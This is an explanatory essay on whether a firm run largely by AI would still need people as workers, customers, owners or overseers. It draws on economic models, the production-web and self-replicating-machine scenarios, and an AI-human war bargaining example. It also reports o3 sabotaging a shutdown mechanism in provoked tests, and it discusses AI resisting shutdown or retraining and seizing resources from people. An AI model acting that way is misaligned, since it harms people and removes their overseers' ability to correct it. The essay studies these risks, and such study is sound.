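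An AI of average human ability has a combined skill of about 1.7. It is much worse than a mixed team, so all fourteen people keep their jobs. But firms can run as many copies of it as they like, and the extra output lowers the price of what the teams sell by about a third. The pay of the coders and writers, whom Imas and his colleagues call specialists, falls from 4.15 to 2.90.

| AI in the economy | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay | Specialists employed | Coordinators employed |
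|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 | 12 | 2 |
| Average human ability | 2.90 | 1.30 | 12 | 2 |
| Better than anyone at tasks, average at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 | 12 | 2 |
| Average at tasks, above the coordination threshold | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 | About 1 |
| Better than anyone at tasks, above the threshold | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 | 0 |

In the last row, all twelve specialists still work, but for barely more than they would get by staying at home. If they could get 0.30 without working, some or all of them would stop. Imas and his colleagues say this row describes AI that has only just become superintelligent, and they don't consider what happens if it improves further.

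In the model, specialists keep their jobs because some markets are small. Buyers in one market will take almost any quantity, while buyers in the other want at most 200 units. Above the coordination threshold, each AI copy produces more as its firm grows, but a firm can't grow large by selling 200 units. In the last row, two human firms of six people each supply 165 of the 187 units sold in the small market. But if a dominant firm could use the same copies in thousands of small markets, it might keep its advantage in all of them.

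In two further examples of how jobs disappear, Imas and his colleagues raise the outside option from 0.25 to 1, equal to the cost of an AI copy. In the first, AI gets better at tasks while its coordination stays the same. As its task skill rises from 3 to about 3.3, a firm that employs both people and AI gradually cuts its specialists from 4.6 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker). In the second, the AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves. All twelve specialists have jobs until AI-only firms become slightly cheaper than human-only ones, at which point the human-only firms vanish and specialist employment immediately drops to zero.

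Whether firms keep employing people depends on whether people and AI produce more together or apart. Suppose people have a skill of 2 at one task and 1 at another, while AI has the reverse. Either group alone has a combined skill of about 1.33, but an equal mix has 1.5. Firms therefore want both, and replace people a few at a time as AI improves. Mixing works badly if people and AI differ mainly in how well they coordinate, because adding poor coordinators to a large firm reduces its gains from size. People and AI then work in separate firms that compete on price, and a tiny improvement in AI can put every human firm out of business. An economy can also lose jobs gradually at first and then suddenly, so steady employment would be weak evidence that jobs were safe.

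Restrepo finds that plentiful compute also causes sudden change, because firms then automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and wages drop at once for people with no other task to move to. Wages adjust smoothly if compute is scarce, since firms automate gradually as more of it becomes available.

So far, AI has had little effect on total employment or pay. *Organizing Intelligence* reports that in the occupations most exposed to AI, junior employment has fallen by 7.7% to 19% and starting pay by 4.2%, while senior employees' jobs and pay have held steady or improved. The clearest losses have been on online freelance platforms, where people mostly work without colleagues whose skills complement their own.

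### When one firm does the hiring

Restrepo assumes that firms compete for workers, as do Imas and his colleagues. A firm that directed most production would be close to the only buyer of labor, a position called monopsony. Economists long thought monopsony was rare outside towns with a single large employer, according to Michigan Public (2026), but Arindrajit Dube argues in *The Wage Standard* that many employers have some monopsony power.

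Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, define a firm's power over wages by how strongly the number of people willing to work for it responds to its pay. The response is weak if other jobs are hard to find, if workers have particular reasons to prefer their current job, or if there are few employers. In the textbook case, if a 1% pay cut loses the firm *e*% of its workers, it pays each worker *e*/(1 + *e*) of what the last worker hired adds to its revenue. If *e* is 4, it pays 80%, and if *e* is 1, it pays half.

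Suppose ten people could each save the firm 5 cents an hour. One would work for half a cent, the next for 1 cent, and so on up to 5 cents. Competing firms would hire all ten at 5 cents. A single employer that paid everyone the same would hire five at 2.5 cents and gain 12.5 cents an hour. To hire a sixth, it would have to raise everyone's pay to 3 cents, and its gain would fall to 12 cents. If its AI could work out the least each person would accept, the employer could hire all ten at those wages, but it would keep nearly half of what they saved.

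Unions and minimum wages limit this power today. The IMF's *Labor Market Models Paint an Incomplete Picture* (2024) reports evidence that mergers of large employers lower pay and that unions and minimum wages soften the effect. In the example, a minimum wage of 5 cents an hour would double both pay and employment, but at 6 cents the firm would replace everyone with AI. At the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, people would keep work like this only if an AI copy cost at least $145 an hour.

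A dominant firm might also sell AI to the businesses that remained. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) find that displaced workers' real wages can fall when AI is cheap and fall again when a powerful supplier raises its price, even though the higher price makes workers more expensive to replace. The dominant firm would still get AI at cost, so it would have no reason to pay its own workers more.

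A job exists only if the firm is willing to pay more than the lowest wage a person will accept. Income from capital or the government would protect people from very low wages, but it could also end their employment. Someone who already received $30 a day would have little reason to spend eight hours earning another 40 cents.

The firm would consider costs besides the wage. Steve Newman objects in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that Smith's argument relies on simplifying assumptions that fail with strong AI. Simple examples of comparative advantage usually leave out the cost of managing the person. Having an AI copy spend three minutes checking each hour of her work would use up the 5 cents she saved. One mistake every thousand hours that cost $50 to fix would do the same, as would a one-in-a-million chance each hour that she caused a $50,000 security breach.

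Smaller companies face these costs too, but security would probably matter more to a dominant firm. If one AI system ran most production, a person with access to it could do far more damage than an employee at one of thousands of companies. The people the firm hired would also have their own aims, so it would need some of the monitoring that Dai expected AI copies to make unnecessary.

The firm could avoid some of the costs of employing people by buying finished goods from them instead. A potter with her own workshop needs no supervisor and no access to the firm's computers, and the firm can inspect each pot before paying for it. She would also regain control over her working day. But the firm would still set the price, and if inspecting a pot cost the firm more than making one, it wouldn't buy any.

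## Whether the firm would need people as customers, owners or overseers

A person whose work costs more to check than it saves could still matter to a dominant firm. She might buy its products, hold some of its shares, vote for the government that regulates it, or notice its mistakes. Each of these could give the firm a reason to keep her as a means to some other goal. The strength of that reason depends on who makes the firm's decisions.

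The firm's decisions might be made by people, such as founders who hold most of the votes, by an AI management that must serve the shareholders, or by an AI system that has goals of its own because its training went wrong. A founder may want to have admirers, live in a safe neighbourhood and stay out of prison. An AI management would pursue whatever its instructions define as the shareholders' interests. An AI system with its own goals might, for example, value steel output for its own sake. In all three cases, the firm is assumed to direct most production, whoever legally owns its assets.

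### Selling to people who have nothing to offer

Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union, liked to tell a story from the 1950s about visiting an automated Ford engine plant. A manager asked how he would collect union dues from the machines, and Reuther asked how the company would get them to buy Fords. His reply contains the usual argument that a firm can't let people become poor, because without customers it would have no sales and so no profit.

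A company can profit by selling to customers who earn their money elsewhere, but a dominant firm would be paying most of its customers itself. Suppose it gives people £100, and they spend it all on bread that costs the firm £60 in flour and machine time. The firm would record a £40 profit on the bread, but the £100 was its own money, so it would be £60 worse off than if it had given them nothing.

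Customers benefit a firm because they give it something in exchange. If customers own land that the firm wants, it can in effect swap bread for land. Once they have nothing it wants, selling to them is the same as feeding them for free. The people who controlled the firm could have it make houses and medicines for them and supply no one else.

An economy can grow while making almost nothing for people. In *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander (2016) imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software, all of which raises profits. A fund run by another algorithm then buys the company, which ends up making batteries only for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. In a simpler version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could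 trade indefinitely even if no person wanted either product.

Alexander doubted that anyone would create such a loop on purpose. The first companies sold to people, and later ones sold to companies that sold to people, so every chain of demand should lead back to a person. But a long chain could drift away from what that person wants. In an invented example, if each of a hundred companies provided 99% of what its customer wanted, the last would provide only about 37% of what the person wanted. Williamson's layers of managers lose some of the original intent in the same way.

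*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario driven by competition. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, because companies without it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web. People get cheap goods for a while, which makes it hard to take the companies to court, since antitrust policy mostly addresses harm to consumers. Eventually the companies no longer need to please anyone, and they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people depend on. Critch tells several versions, including one in which software replaces engineers before managers, to argue that competition leads to the same outcome regardless of which jobs are automated first.

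The weak point in the production web scenario is that the AI managers must at some stage stop serving their shareholders, since no shareholder wants to run out of air. Critch supposes that the managers' real goals came from training on business success and are opaque to people. Competition could also lead to disaster without any such fault in the AI, if boards that paused to check its decisions lost business to rivals. A dominant firm would have no close rivals, so it could pause without this risk. But the production web ends in disaster only if a great many companies go wrong, whereas one faulty AI might be enough in a dominant firm.

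### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) proves that a version of this danger arises in a formal model. Machines use electricity, which is in fixed supply, to make either goods for people or more machines. Each machine's software determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it makes anything else. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself, and the rest of its output is goods for people.

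Now suppose a software error produces a few machines that make slightly more than one copy. If buyers can see exactly what each machine's software does, market prices can contain the problem. The faulty machines sell for nothing, so firms give them too little electricity to multiply. But suppose buyers see only a noisy signal, equal to the number of copies that a machine's parent made plus a random error of at most *a*. A faulty machine that makes *h* copies escapes notice as long as its signal is no higher than 1 + *a*, the highest that an efficient machine could produce. In each generation, its line then multiplies by at least:

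*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

*G* is the probability that the random error is below the value in brackets. Suppose the largest possible error, *a*, is 0.1, and errors become steadily less likely as they approach that limit. A machine that makes 1.05 copies exceeds the highest normal signal 12.5% of the time. If buyers scrap its copies whenever that happens, its line shrinks. A machine that makes 1.01 copies exceeds it only 0.5% of the time, so its line still grows by about 0.5% per generation and doubles in about 140 generations. If the signal were ten times as accurate, a machine could make 1.0001 copies and its line would still grow.

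Ely and Szentes show that if the signal is at all imperfect, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. People in the model own all the electricity and can unplug any machine, but their electricity ends up worthless and they can't tell which machines to unplug. The proof doesn't establish how long the economy takes to reach this outcome. In the example with the more accurate signal, the faulty line needs about 14,000 generations to double, a hundred times as many as with the less accurate one.

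The model's key assumption is that each machine copies its own software onto the machines it makes, so its errors pass to its descendants. A firm could prevent this by loading every new machine from one carefully checked master copy. The model has many small firms that take prices as given, and a dominant firm could insist on a single master copy more easily than they could. But an error in the master copy would reach every machine at once.

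The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object more generally, in *The Selfish Machine*, that competition between AI systems need not favour selfish ones, because people choose which systems to keep and can deliberately select for obedience, as farmers did with cattle. But they accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. In a firm that ran itself, AI might choose which systems to keep instead of people.

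### Owners, voters and the price of a fight

Shareholders may be safer than customers, because an AI management exists to serve them, but this depends largely on its instructions. Alexander points out that an AI told to maximise shareholder value has not been told to keep the shareholders alive. It might accept their deaths if other automated companies replaced them as investors. Instructions to look after shareholders' welfare would avoid that, but would not help people without shares.

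People who own nothing can still vote, sue, riot or cut power lines, and the firm might lose less by keeping them content than by fighting them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) give an example of a conflict between people and AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. If a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% on average, half of the remaining 80%. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%.

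The terms get worse for people as the gap in power widens. If the firm would win a war 99 times in 100 and the fighting would destroy only 1% of the economy, the firm could expect about 98% of the economy from a war and people could expect about 1%. Both sides would still prefer peace, but only on terms that gave people between about 1% and 2%. That might be plenty, since 1% of an economy a thousand times the size of today's would be ten times what the whole world now produces. But if the firm kept growing stronger, it could later demand new terms. People who saw this coming might choose to fight while the odds were still even.

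Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could give both sides a better reason for peace. Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals only partly match the company's, the company will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI will have a reason to resist. They represent the conflict with these illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
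|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking. Both therefore attack and receive 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AI systems could then make small deals that courts would enforce, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer cure. If each deal is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than a successful attack, which would gain the attacker 5,000 units but end the trading. Trade benefits each side only if both keep the peace, so each must also expect the other not to attack. Salib and Goldstein think granting these rights would help signal peaceful intentions.

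Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less conflict today between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups historically traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies were far more evenly matched than people and a very capable AI would be.

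In the model, peace also depends on trade lasting. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which makes later gains count for less, and say that including it would generally mean only that more deals were needed. That holds only if the discount is small. If each deal had more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected value of all future deals would be less than 5,000, and an attack would be worth more. They accept that peace breaks down if both sides know when trading will end. An AI that expected people's work to become worthless to it by a certain date would have a reason to attack before then.

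They concede that their argument fails for an AI that had no use for anyone's help and could defeat people with almost no risk, before they could destroy anything valuable. They think the argument still holds for an AI that is much more powerful than people but short of that point. Such an AI could also profit from human work through comparative advantage, but in the previous example that profit was at most 40 cents per person per day, which is a weak reason to keep the peace.

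Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to reproduce freely, because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have enough reason to cooperate with people. Dai's case for one dominant firm rests on that kind of coordination. The ability that would let copies of one AI run most of production would therefore weaken the peace that trade was meant to secure.

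### People as a check on the machines

A firm that wants to serve people has to know what they want, and people themselves are the best source of that knowledge. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI shopper to writing a contract, since nobody can list every preference in advance. If millions of AI shoppers make small, unrelated mistakes, the mistakes cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. If the shoppers all err in the same direction, the mistakes distort prices. Suppose one AI shopped for everyone and bought slightly too much oat milk. The firm would take the extra sales as a sign that people wanted more oat milk and build more factories to make it.

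Even small errors in how an AI represents someone can matter when that person cares about many things. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang (2025) in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search through an unlimited number of candidates but represent people slightly inaccurately. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on their clones.

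AI will probably get better at predicting what people want, but a firm that intends to serve them could still have reason to consult them for a long time, because their wants change as they live and think. A firm run by an AI with some other goal, such as producing steel, would not have this reason.

People may also catch errors that identical copies of an AI share. In the earlier drug example, five copies of one AI all missed a dangerous side effect 10% of the time. A human reviewer who independently noticed half the missed cases would cut that to 5%. As AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to find but can still raise false alarms. Suppose the AI makes one bad decision in 10,000, and reviewers catch a fifth of the bad ones but wrongly block 1% of the good ones. They would block about 500 good decisions for every bad one they stop. Review would be worthwhile only where a mistake does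 more than 500 times as much harm as a needless delay, which might be true of launching a weapon but not of ordering flour.

The firm could also have a second AI, trained differently, check the first. People would keep an advantage as checkers only if they made different mistakes from both systems, and reviewers who relied on AI summaries would tend to repeat the errors in them. Human owners have another reason to keep some oversight, which is to know whether the AI still serves them, though that oversight would threaten an AI with goals of its own.

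People can also serve as a backup. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. A firm that ran everything on one AI would have good reason to keep people who could do this in case the AI failed, but they would need regular practice. The firm might need only 100,000 of them, so this would not give it a reason to keep the rest of the world's eight billion people. Robots with simple software, separate from the AI, could eventually do the same job.

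### What people use, and what they could do

People could also be an obstacle to the firm. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, including resources and their own survival. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*. An AI with the goal of making steel could make more of it with more energy, and none if someone switched it off, so it could have reason to act against people who use energy or might switch it off, even if it didn't dislike them.

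Suppose the land, water and energy that keep one person alive would earn the firm $3 a day in other uses. If her work saves the firm 40 cents a day, it loses $2.60 a day by leaving her those resources. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that keeping people alive could therefore not be worthwhile. They answer that a powerful AI might instead solve an energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors. A firm that could collect the sun's energy in space could leave the whole planet alone and give up very little, since so little of that energy reaches the Earth. People would be in greater danger earlier, while the firm still had to compete with them for land and power on Earth.

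People's power to interfere with the firm gives them some protection, because the firm might have to bargain with them, but it also gives the firm a reason to take that power away. A human founder would have this motive, and so would an AI.

These arguments show what would help an AI reach its goal, but not that it would go to any length to reach it. An AI whose goal was to make only 1,000 tonnes of steel a year would gain little by seizing a continent, and one with firm rules against harming people might not consider it. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off. Researchers designed those tests to provoke such behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it would in ordinary use.

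A firm could "drop" people in several ways, and they would lose much more in some than in others. It could stop employing people because machines cost less, yet still supply them with everything they need. To stop serving them, it would have to divert what it makes to other uses, as in Alexander's battery company. It would stop obeying people when owners, voters and courts could no longer make it change course, even if it still fed them well. It would stop tolerating them if it took away what they need to live or set out to remove them.

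Human founders could do the first three without any fault in their AI. They would be less likely to stop tolerating people in general, because they are people themselves, with families and friends. Still, rulers have often killed groups they considered useless or dangerous. An AI management that faithfully served shareholders might serve and obey only them. An AI with its own goals could have reasons to do all four. It might still serve people for years while it depended on them, so good treatment early on would be poor evidence of its aims.

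### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Companies and governments have had to care about people partly because they couldn't function without them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence is much of the reason economies, states and cultures have stayed responsive to human interests. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy and loyal. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Losses in one area could also speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could spend money on lobbying to weaken the laws that protect them.

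Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), named after the "resource curse". A government funded by oil can neglect its schools because its income doesn't depend on what its citizens know. Drago and Laine expect AI to give companies and governments a similar source of income, and so less reason to invest in people.

History lends this some support. Trammell and Ho note that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, when employers needed workers who could read and who lived close together in cities. The same conditions made it easier to organise strikes and demand the vote. But Trammell and Ho think the argument may be too fatalistic, and their example of pensioners and disabled people shows that people can keep receiving support without doing useful work. They explain that support might last even among the rich,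 because each wealthy person pays taxes knowing that the others fund a legal system that would punish anyone who cheated. This could continue without anyone needing the recipients, as long as each taxpayer expects the rest to keep enforcing the rule.

A dominant firm could upset that arrangement because it might pay most of the taxes. If one taxpayer in a thousand refuses to pay, the other 999 can fund the police. But to collect from a firm that supplies 90% of its revenue, a government has to rely on the remaining 10%, and perhaps on the firm's own AI.

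Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. When it discovered large oil fields in 1969, it already had a working democracy and honest courts, and it used the income to build a public fund. This suggests that people could use the influence they still have to write protections into law before AI makes their work dispensable. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to teach, nurse and defend the country, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs nobody. AI advisers might also help by warning people when they are losing influence and bargaining on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that faithful advisers would be enough, since people would still face pressure to hand over more decisions.

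### Reasons that don't depend on usefulness

A firm that valued people for their own sake would support them without any of these reasons. In the earlier example, a firm that cared only about profit would stop supporting a person who cost $3 a day and saved it 40 cents. A firm that valued her life going well at $10 a day would keep supporting her, even if a better machine reduced the 40 cents to nothing. If the firm became rich enough, even a little concern could be enough, because supporting everyone would take only a tiny part of its wealth.

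Such concern protects some animals but not others. Wild pandas have no votes and do no work, yet China protects them because people value their existence. Farmers keep billions of chickens because they are useful, and most of these chickens live short and crowded lives. Being useful to a stronger party can therefore keep a population large without giving its members good lives.

The firm's founders may already care about people, but they can die or sell their shares. An AI management would care about people only if its instructions or training made it do so, and an AI with its own goals might value something slightly different from what its developers intended. If it valued only people's comfort, it might keep them fed and healthy but never let them decide anything important. Caring about their freedom would give it a reason to obey them on some matters even when it thought they were mistaken.

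Competition could also weaken that concern. If two firms were otherwise alike and one spent a tenth of its income on people while the other reinvested everything, the second would grow faster. A dominant firm would face much less of this pressure. It could keep spending on people for as long as it wanted, but nobody else would be strong enough to step in if it stopped.
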